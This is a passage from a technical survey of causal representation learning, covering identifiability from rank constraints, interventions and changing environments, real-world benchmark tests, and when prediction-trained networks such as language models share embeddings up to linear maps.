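Some latent variables have no indicators of their own. For example, general ability might influence verbal, numerical and spatial ability, each of which influences several tests. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) uses ranks to find such hierarchies.

The calculation for three indicators also works when the indicators are themselves latent variables. If the three abilities have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, their loadings on general ability are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In the rank conditions, one test from each group can replace the ability it measures, because the test's noise doesn't affect its covariances with tests in other groups.

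But the correlations among three abilities can't test whether general ability exists. Verbal ability could instead influence numerical ability, and both could influence spatial ability. These three direct effects can reproduce any three correlations. With four abilities, a single general factor implies the tetrad constraints, whereas a graph with an arrow between every pair doesn't. If the constraints hold, the general factor is the simpler explanation, but an unusual combination of direct effects could also satisfy them.

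### Discrete latent variables

A latent variable that takes only a few values doesn't allow linear mixing. If z₁ and z₂ are each 0 or 1, then z₁ + 0.5z₂ takes four values, so it can't replace either of them. The possible changes of variables permute a finite number of states.

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* studies K binary latent variables that influence one another and also affect the observed data. Given the latent variables, the observed variables are independent. They may be continuous, binary or counts. The theorem requires four main conditions:

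- Every combination of latent values can occur, and the latent variables have only the conditional independences that their graph implies.
- Each observed variable responds more strongly when all the latent variables that affect it are 1 than when any of them is 0. This prevents us from exchanging the labels 0 and 1.
- Two separate sets of K observed variables each pair every latent variable with a different variable that it affects. Each latent variable also affects at least one observed variable outside both sets.
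- No latent variable's set of affected variables contains another's.

These conditions, together with technical conditions on the response distributions, determine the model for almost all parameter values, up to the order of the latent variables. The observed variables in the third condition may depend on several latent variables, so they needn't be dedicated indicators. The paper's introduction describes the latent graph as unique up to relabelling, but its formal definition also treats Markov equivalent graphs as the same, so the directions of the edges in a chain, for example, remain unknown.

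To see why the last condition matters, suppose that every question that requires reasoning also requires algebra. We can then replace "has mastered reasoning" with a variable that is 1 if a student has mastered both skills or neither. Every question still depends on the same number of latent variables, and students who have mastered both skills still have the value 1 on both variables. If the model allows any interaction between the skills, both descriptions fit the data. A corollary shows that the condition is unnecessary when the effects of the skills add up, because the new description would require an interaction.

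#### Estimating the graph

The method first fits the distribution of the latent variables and their effects on the data, with a penalty on the number of effects. It then draws simulated latent values from the fitted distribution. Finally, it applies greedy equivalence search, which adds and removes arrows to improve a score that balances fit against complexity.

Drawing too many simulated observations can lead the search to add arrows that reflect only errors in the fitted distribution. With N real observations, these errors are about 1/√N. In n simulated observations, a false dependence of this size improves the log-likelihood by about n/N, while the penalty for an extra arrow grows only like log n. The theorem therefore requires n to grow more slowly than N log N.

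In simulations with five latent variables in a chain and Gaussian observations, the estimated graphs had an average of 0.38 errors with 1,000 observations and none with 10,000. An error is a missing, extra or reversed arrow, including arrows to observed variables. A 2021 method by Kivva and colleagues made about 22 errors with 10,000 observations. That method has to separate up to 2⁵ = 32 clusters, but it assumes less, since in its theory the type of noise and the number of latent variables don't have to be known in advance.

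Binary data were harder. With 13 latent variables, 7,000 observations and 81 true arrows, the method averaged about 14 errors on binary data and one on Gaussian data. The simulations also met the conditions of a stricter theorem, which requires two dedicated indicators for each latent variable, so they don't test how well the method works under the weaker conditions.

Another experiment used 10,000 pictures of balls on a seesaw. Two latent variables represented whether each of two positions on a tray held a ball. A ball on the other side rose with probability 0.8 if both positions were filled and 0.2 otherwise. When it rose, it usually revealed a fourth ball. The method was given the number of latent variables, four, and recovered the graph exactly from pictures reduced to 16 by 16 black or white pixels.

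This graph is a favourable case because no other graph is Markov equivalent to it, so the direction of every arrow is determined. The two tray balls form an unshielded collider at the third, rising ball, and the arrow between the third and fourth balls must point to the fourth, since reversing it would create more colliders. The experiment also goes slightly beyond the theorem because some combinations of latent values never occur, as the fourth ball is never visible when the third is down.

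The researchers' real data were the times that 620 American students took to answer 29 mathematics questions in the TIMSS 2019 assessment. They used the test designers' list of the skills each question requires and estimated only the graph between the seven skills. The estimated graph contained a directed path through knowing, applying and reasoning, and linked number skills to algebra and to data and probability. The researchers considered this consistent with the curriculum. But nobody knows the true graph, and response times may reflect how quickly students work as well as what they have mastered.

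### Graphs that passive data cannot distinguish

Real latent variables may not have dedicated indicators. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (Dai, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) determines what can be learned from passive data without assuming such indicators or similar restrictions on the graph. The theory covers linear models with independent non-Gaussian noise, including models with feedback loops.

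A latent variable that affects only one other variable is redundant, because we can treat it as part of that variable's noise and connect its causes directly to that variable. Dai and colleagues prove that an acyclic graph has no redundant latent variables if each latent variable directly affects at least two other variables. If the graph has feedback loops, every group of latent variables must directly affect at least two variables outside the group. Once we remove the redundant latent variables, the data determine how many remain.

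Two graphs without redundant latent variables are indistinguishable if they allow the same mixing matrices from noise terms to observed variables, up to the order and scale of the columns. Suppose two latent variables affect the same three observed variables, which don't influence one another. Without an arrow between the latent variables, the two columns of effects can contain any numbers. Adding an arrow in either direction changes how we calculate the columns but not which columns are possible, so we can't tell whether the latent variables influence each other.

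Now suppose that one latent variable influences a second, and that each has two dedicated indicators. The first latent variable affects the second pair of indicators only through the second latent variable, so its effects on that pair must be proportional to the second latent variable's effects. If it affected the pair directly instead, the effects wouldn't usually be proportional. This proportionality is a rank condition on the mixing matrix, and Dai and colleagues prove that such conditions determine exactly which graphs are equivalent.

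Even when the data determine the graph, they may not determine the size of an effect. Suppose a latent variable L affects both x₁ and x₂, and x₁ also affects x₂:

x₁ = L + e₁ and x₂ = x₁ + L + e₂.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x₂ = 2L + e₁ + e₂. ICA can recover the columns of effects but doesn't identify which non-Gaussian source is the latent variable and which is the noise of x₁. If we exchange L and e₁, the same data satisfy x₁ = L + e₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ − L + e₂. The graph is the same, but the direct effect of x₁ on x₂ is now 2 instead of 1. We could find out which effect is correct by intervening to raise x₁ by one unit and measuring how much x₂ changes.

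## Identification from interventions and changing environments

We can directly change an observed variable such as x₁, but latent variables are harder to experiment on because we don't know in advance which functions of the data they are. However, we can often disturb a system without knowing exactly what we changed, and compare the data before and after. Causal representation learning uses such comparisons to recover the latent variables and their causal graph.

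In an example from Moran and Aragam, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to delete, weaken or activate one gene at a time, and then record the activity of many genes in each cell. Each intervention produces one data set, also called an environment. The theory assumes that the distribution of the latent variables changes between environments but the mixing function does not. The researchers know which gene they edited but not which latent variable responded, so the target of the intervention is unknown.

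A hard intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, though the variable may still be random. A do-intervention is a hard intervention that fixes the variable at a constant. A soft intervention only changes how the variable depends on its causes.

### Two interventions on two latent variables

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) studies the case in which both the mixing function and the equations between the latent variables are linear. The method compares inverse covariance matrices between environments. An example with two variables is enough to show why this works.

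Let z₁ be a temperature and z₂ a resistance, both measured as deviations from their averages, with z₁ = e₁ and z₂ = z₁ + e₂. The noise terms are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Two sensors each respond to both variables:

x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂.

Solving backwards gives z₁ = x₁ − x₂, z₂ = 2x₂ − x₁ and e₂ = 3x₂ − 2x₁. We want to find the first two formulas from the sensor readings alone.

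Up to a constant, the log density of the readings is −½(e₁² + e₂²). In terms of the readings, the sum of squares is 5x₁² − 14x₁x₂ + 10x₂². The inverse covariance matrix contains these coefficients, with 5 and 10 on the diagonal and −7, half of −14, in the other two entries. We can therefore calculate the expanded expression from data, but not the two squares that make it up. An intervention changes one equation, and so changes one of the squares.

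| Environment | Sum of squares | Expanded | Change from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | (x₁ − x₂)² + (3x₂ − 2x₁)² | 5x₁² − 14x₁x₂ + 10x₂² | |
| Variance of z₁ reduced to ¼ | 4(x₁ − x₂)² + (3x₂ − 2x₁)² | 8x₁² − 20x₁x₂ + 13x₂² | 3x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 3x₂² |
| z₂ cut off from z₁, so z₂ = e₂ | (x₁ − x₂)² + (2x₂ − x₁)² | 2x₁² − 6x₁x₂ + 5x₂² | −3x₁² + 8x₁x₂ − 5x₂² |

The change in the second row equals 3(x₁ − x₂)², a multiple of a single square, so the difference between the two inverse covariance matrices has rank one. We can also read the latent variable off the square, because x₁ − x₂ is z₁. The change in the third row isn't a multiple of any single square, and the corresponding matrix has rank two.

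Squires and colleagues prove that this holds generally. An intervention on one latent variable removes one square and adds another, so the difference has rank at most two. If the variable has no causes, both squares contain only that variable, and the rank is one. We can therefore use the rank to determine whether the unknown target has causes. There is one exception, which the theorem excludes by assumption. If the intervention on z₂ had changed only the variance of e₂, the difference would have been a multiple of (3x₂ − 2x₁)², and we would have mistaken e₂ for a latent variable without causes.

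We find z₂ using the third environment, where it is independent of z₁. Up to scale, 2x₂ − x₁ is the only weighted sum of the readings that is uncorrelated with x₁ − x₂ in that environment. Regressing this sum on z₁ in the first environment gives a slope of 1, which is the effect of temperature on resistance.

In larger graphs the procedure works down from the causes to the effects. We first find the variables whose differences have rank one, and remove their directions from the other differences. Any difference whose rank then drops to one belongs to a variable whose causes we have already found. We repeat this until no variables are left.

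Both interventions were necessary. Without the third environment, we could again replace the true pair with its noise terms, z₁ and e₂, which don't influence each other. Without the second, the difference of rank two would still show that one variable influences the other, but not which variables they are. For example, w₁ = z₁ − 2z₂ and w₂ = 2z₁ + z₂ fit the remaining two environments as well as the true pair does. The variance of w₁ is 5 in both. In one environment, w₂ equals −w₁ plus independent noise. In the other, w₂ is independent of w₁, as if an intervention had cut it off from its cause. Squires and colleagues prove that in the worst case we need an intervention on every latent variable.

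### Why a soft intervention leaves a variable mixed with its causes

Suppose that the intervention on resistance only halves the effect of temperature, so that z₂ = z₁ + e₂ becomes z₂ = 0.5z₁ + e₂. Let w = z₂ − 0.5z₁, which equals 0.5z₁ + e₂ before the intervention and e₂ afterwards. If we replace z₂ with w and adjust the mixing function to match, the new model describes all the data equally well, but the intervention now appears to be a hard intervention on w.

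Most other variables of the form z₂ + cz₁ also fit the data, if we treat them as the target of a soft intervention. If we know that the intervention was hard, c must be 0, because with any other value the variable would still depend on z₁ after the intervention. But we can't tell from these environments whether the intervention was hard. If we wrongly assume it was, we can fit the data perfectly and still recover the wrong variable. A second intervention on z₂, with a different effect of temperature, would usually reveal the mistake.

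The graph also becomes ambiguous. In a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, we can replace z₃ with z₃ + cz₁, which adds a direct arrow from z₁ to z₃. With one soft intervention per latent variable, Squires and colleagues can determine whether one variable influences another, but not whether it does so directly.

This is a practical problem in genetics. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that soft interventions are common there, for example when researchers use RNA interference to reduce a gene's activity.

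### Nonlinear mixing and pairs of interventions

If the mixing function is nonlinear, the inverse covariance matrices no longer have such a simple form, but the log densities do. Let p be the density without an intervention and q the density with an intervention on z₂. Then

log q(x) − log p(x) = log q(z₂ | z₁) − log p(z₂ | z₁).

The equations of the other variables cancel because the intervention doesn't change them. The term for how the mixing function stretches space cancels too, as in time-contrastive learning. The difference therefore depends only on the target and its direct causes.

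If the target of an intervention has no causes, the difference in log density between data with and without the intervention depends only on the target. If the target z₂ has causes z₁, the difference also depends on z₁ through p(z₂ | z₁), even when the intervention is hard. But if two different hard interventions give z₂ the densities q and r, the difference between their log densities is log q(z₂) − log r(z₂), which does not contain z₁. Comparing the two interventions therefore makes it possible to isolate z₂ without assuming a particular form for the equations or the mixing function.

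*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that two distinct hard interventions on each latent variable are enough to identify the latent variables in this general setting. If there are only two latent variables, one hard intervention on each is enough, apart from exceptional cases. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) does not need pairs of interventions, because it assumes that the latent equations are linear with Gaussian noise. The differences in log density are then quadratic in the latent variables, as in the table of squares.

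Do-interventions give more direct information. If we fix z₂ at zero in the sensor example, the readings become x₁ = 2z₁ and x₂ = z₁, so 2x₂ − x₁ stays constant and must be z₂. Ahuja and colleagues (2023) proved identifiability from do-interventions for polynomial mixing functions. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) uses do-interventions that fix several variables at once. For example, if one environment fixes z₁ and z₂ and another fixes z₂ and z₃, only multiples of z₂ are constant in both.

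The table compares the main theorems. Its entries for the results of Ahuja et al. and Varıcı et al. are based on comparisons by Squires et al. and Ng et al.

| Result | Latent equations | Mixing function | Interventions | What we can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one soft per latent variable | direct and indirect influences; each variable mixed with its causes |
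| Squires and colleagues | linear | linear | one hard per latent variable | variables and graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues (2023) | may be nonlinear | polynomial | one do-intervention per latent variable | variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | linear, Gaussian noise | nonlinear | one hard per latent variable | variables and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | general | general | two hard per latent variable | variables and graph |
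| Varıcı and colleagues (2024) | nonlinear | linear | one soft per latent variable | graph; some variables mixed with direct causes |
| Varıcı and colleagues (2025) | general | general | two hard per latent variable | variables and graph |
| Ng and colleagues | nonlinear, Gaussian noise | general | many environments, soft or hard | graph; some variables mixed with direct causes |

"General" still means a smooth, invertible mixing function. The results in every row except the last also assume that each intervention changes a single latent variable.

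The word "unknown" can be misleading in this literature. Ng and colleagues list the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues among those that require knowing which environments share a target. They prove that, for interventions on single variables, this is equivalent to knowing the targets, up to the variables' names. An experimenter with fifty drugs who doesn't know which ones act on the same process lacks this information.

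Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, mainly aim to recover the graph. They need at most one unknown intervention per latent variable and don't assume the number of latent variables is known, but they restrict how the latent variables connect to the observed ones.

### Environments that change several variables at once

Outside the laboratory, environments rarely differ in exactly one latent variable. Ng and colleagues allow soft changes to any number of variables and still recover the whole graph without knowing which ones changed. They assume that each latent variable is a function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise.

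Their proof finds the variables without effects first, by looking at how the log density curves. Suppose z₂ = z₁² + e₂, with both noise terms standard Gaussians. The log density is −½z₁² − ½(z₂ − z₁²)², plus a constant. Its second derivative with respect to z₂ is −1 everywhere, while its second derivative with respect to z₁ is −1 − 6z₁² + 2z₂, which varies from point to point. The constant second derivative therefore identifies z₂ as the variable without effects. We can then find its causes, set it aside and repeat the search. If the equations were linear, both second derivatives would be constant, and we couldn't tell cause from effect this way.

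The theorem still allows a variable to be mixed with some of its direct causes, but only those that also directly cause everything the variable causes. So in the chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃, we can recover z₂ on its own, because if we mixed z₁ into it, we would have to add an arrow from z₁ to z₃ to explain the data. We can't recover z₃ on its own, because it has no effects that would reveal whether z₂ is mixed into it.

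This generality requires many environments. For two latent variables joined by one arrow, the theorem requires eight environments that differ from one another in sufficiently varied ways, while the linear theorem with hard interventions requires three. Ng and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations.

In *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) make weaker assumptions and accept a less detailed answer. They try to recover, as a single block, all the variables that at least one intervention changes. For example, if every command to a robot arm changes both the shoulder and elbow angles, we may be unable to separate the two angles from each other, but we can still separate them from everything else in the picture.

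Two conditions replace the usual requirements of single targets and paired hard interventions. First, the block must contain every direct cause of its members, so if the shoulder's angle influences the elbow's, a block that includes the elbow's angle must also include the shoulder's. Second, the interventions must differ enough. At almost every point, the gradients of their log density differences with respect to the latent variables must span as many dimensions as the block has variables, so a block of two angles requires at least two different commands.

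Most of these theorems also assume that no hidden common cause connects the latent variables. *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) drops this assumption but requires the latent graph as an input. In the paper's example, doctors want to separate the effects of sleep and of a drug on recordings of brain activity, while social and economic factors influence both sleep and the choice of drug. The paper's algorithm takes the graph and a list of interventions and determines which variables we can separate from which others. The result is useful for planning an experiment, but someone who doesn't yet know the latent variables will seldom know their graph.

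### Invariance without causality

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* that much of this literature depends less on causality than it appears to. An intervention on z₂ changes z₂ and its effects but not the distribution of the other variables. One can therefore train an encoder to keep the distribution of part of its representation the same while preserving as much information as possible. They show that 30 earlier identifiability results follow from this idea, including results that use several views of the same factors or successive moments in time.

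They tested the argument on a simulated chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ by replacing z₂ with fresh random values while z₃ still depended on the old ones. No real intervention could do this, since it changes a cause without changing its effect, but it leaves the distributions of z₁ and z₃ unchanged. An autoencoder trained to keep the distributions of two coordinates the same recovered z₁ and z₃ as a block. Predicting the true variables from this block gave an R² of 0.86 for z₁, 0.87 for z₃ and 0.07 for z₂.

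The experiment shows that a method can find latent variables without a genuine intervention, but not that any invariance is enough. In the sensor example, cutting z₂ off from z₁ leaves the distribution of z₁ unchanged, but also that of z₁ − 2z₂. Yao and colleagues assume that such coincidences don't occur. We could rule this one out with another intervention that gave z₂ a different variance.

Yao and colleagues stress that we need causal assumptions to recover the arrows of the graph and to predict the effect of a new intervention. In their artificial experiment, comparing z₃ before and after the change would wrongly suggest that z₂ has no effect on z₃.

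They also applied the idea to videos of groups of three ants, to estimate how exposure to a chemical changed grooming. They used a penalty to make the classifier's error similar across experiments. At a suitable strength, the penalty reduced the bias in the estimated effect from about 100 per cent of the true effect to 20 per cent, averaged over 20 runs, for one of two ways of sampling the labelled videos. This is evidence that invariance is useful on real data but, as with the brain recordings, it doesn't test whether the method identified the true latent variables.

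### A test with polarised light

Such a test needs a real system whose latent variables we know. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) uses a light tunnel described in *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024). A lamp at one end has adjustable red, green and blue brightness. The light passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors along the way measure its intensity. The five latent variables are the three brightness settings and the two polariser angles.

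The polarisers dim the light by an amount that depends on the difference between their angles, and reflections at the edge of the picture show each angle separately. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five factors from the pictures, so the pictures contained enough information to determine them.

The researchers tested one method from each of three families, with five random starts. They chose the settings themselves, so they could make the factors influence one another exactly as each method assumed, and only the mixing was real. They also built a noise-free simulator of the tunnel and ran every method on its output, to see whether the real pictures caused any failure.

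The first was the method of Buchholz and colleagues, which received 10,000 pictures from each of six environments.

| Pictures | MCC | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.285 | 7.6 |
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |

The errors are again missing, extra or reversed arrows, here among only ten pairs of variables. On the real pictures, the five runs also produced very different graphs. Gamella and colleagues blame the noise. The lamp flickers, the camera adds errors, and the polarisers change the strength of both, but the method's implementation assumes that the same factors always produce the same picture. This is the most likely explanation, but the simulated pictures may differ from the real ones in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would test this more directly. The simulated result is also less impressive than it looks, because the entangled pair of codes in the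 earlier example also had an MCC of 0.89.

The second method compares several views and tries to recover the factors they share. It recovered the lamp's colours from the pictures and the light-sensor readings, even though different colours can produce similar readings, which violates one of the method's assumptions. It failed to recover the polariser angles from the pictures and the angle-sensor readings, even though these sensors measure the angles almost perfectly. The encoder for the pictures had not learned the angles, although it had the same architecture as the network that learned them from labels.

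The third method, CITRIS, uses a time series and labels for which factor each intervention changes. On average, the coordinates assigned to a factor predicted it with an R² of 0.09 on real data and 0.12 on simulated data, while the largest R² for a wrong pairing of coordinates and factor was above 0.6 on both. The researchers left out a step from the original work that uses the true factors to choose among trained models, because a real user wouldn't have the true factors.

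### Broken assumptions or failed training

The method of Buchholz and colleagues worked fairly well on the simulator but failed in the tunnel, which points to a violated assumption. The other two methods did about equally badly on both, so camera noise can't be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues suspect a combination of wrong assumptions and poor optimisation, but say they can't rule out unsuitable architectures or too little data. For the polariser angles, poor estimation seems the better explanation, because the pictures contained the angles and the architecture could represent them, but training without labels didn't find them.

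To rule out simpler causes, the researchers searched widely over training settings, reproduced the original synthetic experiments, and consulted the methods' authors where they needed help, but preprocessing and network design still drastically affected some results. The training task can matter as much. Li and colleagues tested causal constraints on CausalVerse, a visual benchmark, combining them with reconstruction, contrastive learning and the prediction of hidden parts of the input. They found that the constraints' effectiveness depended strongly on the task.

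Acartürk and colleagues tested their block method on a harder visual problem, estimating the pose of a simulated robot. Successive frames depended on one another, the interventions were imperfect and the number of latent variables was uncertain, so the experiment violated even their weaker assumptions. They report, encouragingly, that the code retained significant information about the variables in the block. But recovering a block also requires excluding information about everything outside it, and the simulation lacks the camera noise that seems to have made the first method fail in the tunnel.

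Estimation can be difficult even when every assumption holds. Squires and colleagues fitted their linear model to measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene, then used the fitted model to generate artificial data with known latent variables. They recovered the model from the artificial data, but used between one million and 100 million samples. Estimation is difficult because the method has to test whether a noisy matrix has rank one, and weak effects are easy to mistake for sampling error.

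Researchers have studied estimation much less than identifiability. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) presents a method for noisy, finite samples that improves estimates by sharing information across environments. But the method assumes that the causal graph and the target of every intervention are known, and that the variables are mixed linearly by a matrix whose columns are orthogonal.

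## What prediction training fixes about a network's representation

The methods described so far are designed to recover latent variables, but most large networks are trained to predict. A classifier predicts a picture's label, and a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training doesn't specify what a network's internal quantities should represent, but accurate prediction still restricts them, and for the last layer we can work out how much.

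### Two networks that make the same predictions

Many predictors end in the same way. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x) with M entries, called the embedding. It also has a vector g(y) for each possible output y, called the unembedding. The probability of an output depends on the inner product of the two:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′.

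*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that this form covers deep classifiers, the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, and BERT, which fills in missing words. It also covers contrastive learners, which learn to pick an input's match from a set of candidates.

Suppose a second network, with embedding f̃ and unembedding g̃, gives the same probabilities for every input. If we take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, y and y₀, the sums in the denominators cancel, so

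f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f̃(x)·(g̃(y) − g̃(y₀)).

We write this equation for M different outputs y, and collect the differences g(y) − g(y₀) as the columns of a matrix L, and those for the second network as the columns of L̃. Then Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x). If both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = A f̃(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ.

The matrix A is the same for every input, so the two embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. The diversity condition requires L and L̃ to be invertible, which is possible only with at least M + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and embeddings with at most a few thousand entries, so it can easily meet the condition. A classifier with ten labels and a 512-entry embedding can't, because ten labels give only nine independent differences.

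For example, suppose the next word is always "tea", "coffee" or "milk", and the embedding has two coordinates. One network has unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for the three words, so the first coordinate of its embedding is the log odds of coffee against tea, and the second is the log odds of milk against tea. Another network has unembeddings (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). If the first network's embedding is (a, b), the second makes the same predictions with (a, b − a), so its second coordinate is the log odds of milk against coffee. Both sets of coordinates are easy to interpret, and the predictions are the same with either.

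### What carries over from one network to the other

A linear probe for a concept computes a score w·f(x) + b. Since f(x) = A f̃(x), a probe on the second network with weights Aᵀw and the same b gives the same scores. So if a linear probe can detect a concept in one network's last layer, another linear probe can detect it equally well in the other's. This holds for the best possible probes, but if we penalise large weights or have few training examples, the probe we find may work better in one network than in the other.

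Equivalent networks can differ in what each coordinate represents and in the angles between directions. In the first network above, a probe for the log odds of milk against tea needs only the second coordinate, while in the second network it needs both. The directions from tea to coffee and from tea to milk are at 90 degrees in the first network and 45 degrees in the second, so a cosine similarity between two concept directions can depend on which of two equivalent networks we trained. R² is therefore a better score than MCC for comparing such networks.

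The theorem also doesn't relate the embedding to the factors that generated the data. Under the diversity condition, the embedding is a linear transformation of the log probability ratios, so it contains no information that isn't in the predictions. If we train a network to name the colour of a square, and its predictions depend only on colour, its last layer contains no information about the square's position or size. All perfect classifiers will agree with one another without recovering either of those factors.

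### Linear properties that all equivalent networks share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two networks to have embeddings of different sizes. Suppose we add a third entry to the embedding in the drinks example and set the third entry of every unembedding to zero. The new entry doesn't affect the predictions, so it can be any function of the input. A probe that relies on it may work in one network and fail in another that makes the same predictions.

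In general, only part of each embedding and each unembedding contributes to the inner products. Marconato and colleagues prove that two networks make the same predictions exactly when invertible linear maps take one network's contributing parts to the other's and preserve the inner products. The contributing parts then have the same dimension in both networks, even if the full embeddings don't.

They use this result to explain why researchers find the same linear patterns in many language models. One well-known pattern is that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those for "lucky" and "luckiest". For unembeddings, the two differences are parallel within the contributing part exactly when, in every context,

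log [p(easy)/p(easiest)] = β log [p(lucky)/p(luckiest)]

for some non-zero constant β. If β = 2, for instance, then "easy" is four times as likely as "easiest" whenever "lucky" is twice as likely as "luckiest". This is a statement about probabilities alone, so it holds for all networks that make the same predictions or for none. It doesn't depend on meaning, and could hold for four random strings.

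Another pattern concerns questions about a text. Let s be the sentence "All roads lead to Rome" and q the question "What is the written language?". A network represents the question linearly if, for every text s,

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + c,

where B and c depend on the question but not on the text. We can then predict the network's answer from f(s) with a linear probe, before the question appears. If f = A f̃, the second network satisfies the same kind of equation with A⁻¹BA in place of B and A⁻¹c in place of c. Without the diversity condition, the property still carries over if the directions it involves lie within the contributing parts.

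This explains why equivalent networks share a linear pattern, but not why the pattern exists. It also means that finding a linear pattern in five networks with identical predictions is in effect one observation, since after finding it in one we could infer it in the other four.

The theory doesn't fully explain why researchers can often see parallel patterns using principal component analysis. Large irregular variation outside the contributing part of the representation would dominate the principal components and hide these patterns. Since the patterns are usually visible, Marconato and colleagues infer that this variation is small in practice. This may be because the diversity condition happens to hold, or because the architecture and training algorithm favour solutions with little such variation.

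### When the labels reveal the generating factors

To connect the embedding to true factors, we need an assumption about how the labels depend on them. Suppose that each picture has a vector of factors z of length 1, and that each class a has a centre v_a, also of length 1. Within a class, the density of z is proportional to exp(κ v_a·z), so most pictures have factors near the centre. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

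p(a|z) = exp(κ v_a·z) / Σ exp(κ v_b·z), where the sum runs over all classes b.

This has the same form as the network's output, with z as the embedding and κv_a as the unembedding. If each picture determines its factors and the classes are varied enough, the argument of Roeder and colleagues applies with the true process in place of the second network. The embedding of a classifier that predicts perfectly must then be an invertible linear function of z.

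*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) proves results of this kind for factors on a sphere. The map from the factors to the learned representation is linear. If the network scales its representation to length 1, the map preserves lengths, so it is a rotation or reflection. In either case, the representation may still mix the factors.

The conclusion depends on the assumed distribution. For example, if the classes differ only in the variance of a zero-mean Gaussian factor, a perfect classifier needs only the factor's square, as in time-contrastive learning. Its last layer may therefore lose the factor's sign.

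Contrastive learning needs a similar assumption. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues, which shows that a contrastive learner recovers the factors up to a rotation, reflection or shift. The theorem assumes that the augmentations spread the factors equally in all directions. An augmentation that changed colour much more than position would violate this assumption. Nelson and colleagues point out that we can't check the assumption without access to the true factors.

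They also say the cross-entropy work is the only one in this group with results from a real model on real data. In that work, a network was trained to treat each picture as its own class, and linear probes could then decode concepts on ImageNet-X, a set of annotated photographs. This result is consistent with linear recovery, but it doesn't show that the network separated the concepts.

### Almost the same predictions

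Two trained networks never make exactly the same predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that networks whose predictions are close in KL divergence can still have embeddings that are not nearly linear functions of each other.

Suppose one network gives a picture probabilities of 0.998 for cat, 0.0019 for dog and 0.0001 for truck, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence between these predictions is only 0.0053. But the log ratio of dog to truck is 2.94 in the first network and −2.94 in the second, and the proof of linear identifiability relies on such ratios. If we divide the probabilities of dog and truck by 100 in both networks and add the probability removed to cat, the divergence falls by a factor of 100, while the log ratios stay the same.

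Nielsen and colleagues turn this into a general construction. In one network, the classes are arranged around a circle, and each group of pictures lies close to the unembedding of its own class. A second network has the classes in a different order, and each group of pictures moves with its class. Every picture keeps the same most likely label, but the next most likely labels change. Lengthening the unembeddings in both networks shrinks the probabilities of the other labels towards zero, so the two networks' predictions converge. The embeddings stay where they are, and for a suitable reordering, no linear map turns one network's embeddings into the other's.

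In a simulation of this construction, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length of the unembeddings increased from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for embeddings that differ by an invertible linear map, stayed at or below 0.001.

Two networks can also have very different embeddings when both come arbitrarily close to zero training loss, if each training input has only one correct label. The loss keeps falling as the unembeddings get longer, so no network reaches the minimum, and a theorem about networks at the minimum doesn't apply. This case is realistic for language models because a long passage of training text often occurs only once, with a single next token.

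Their experiment with trained networks is less conclusive. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels, using embeddings with only two entries. In one network the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their predictions weren't close. The experiment shows that similar performance doesn't guarantee similar embeddings, but not how often trained networks with nearly identical predictions differ. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for ten classes.

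Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between predictions that does limit how dissimilar the embeddings can be. It compares how log probabilities vary across inputs and outputs, so unlikely outputs count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε and the embeddings have M dimensions, their dissimilarity (0 means a match) is at most 2Mε. This bound is informative only when it is below 1. With 1,000 dimensions, ε would have to be below 0.0005. The two CIFAR-10 networks had only two dimensions, so ε would have to be below 0.25, but their distance was about 1.55.

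Some evidence suggests that larger networks do better than the worst case. On an artificial classification task with 20 random seeds per setting, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar embeddings. Roeder and colleagues likewise found that embeddings approached a linear relationship with more data, larger networks and longer training.

### Inner layers

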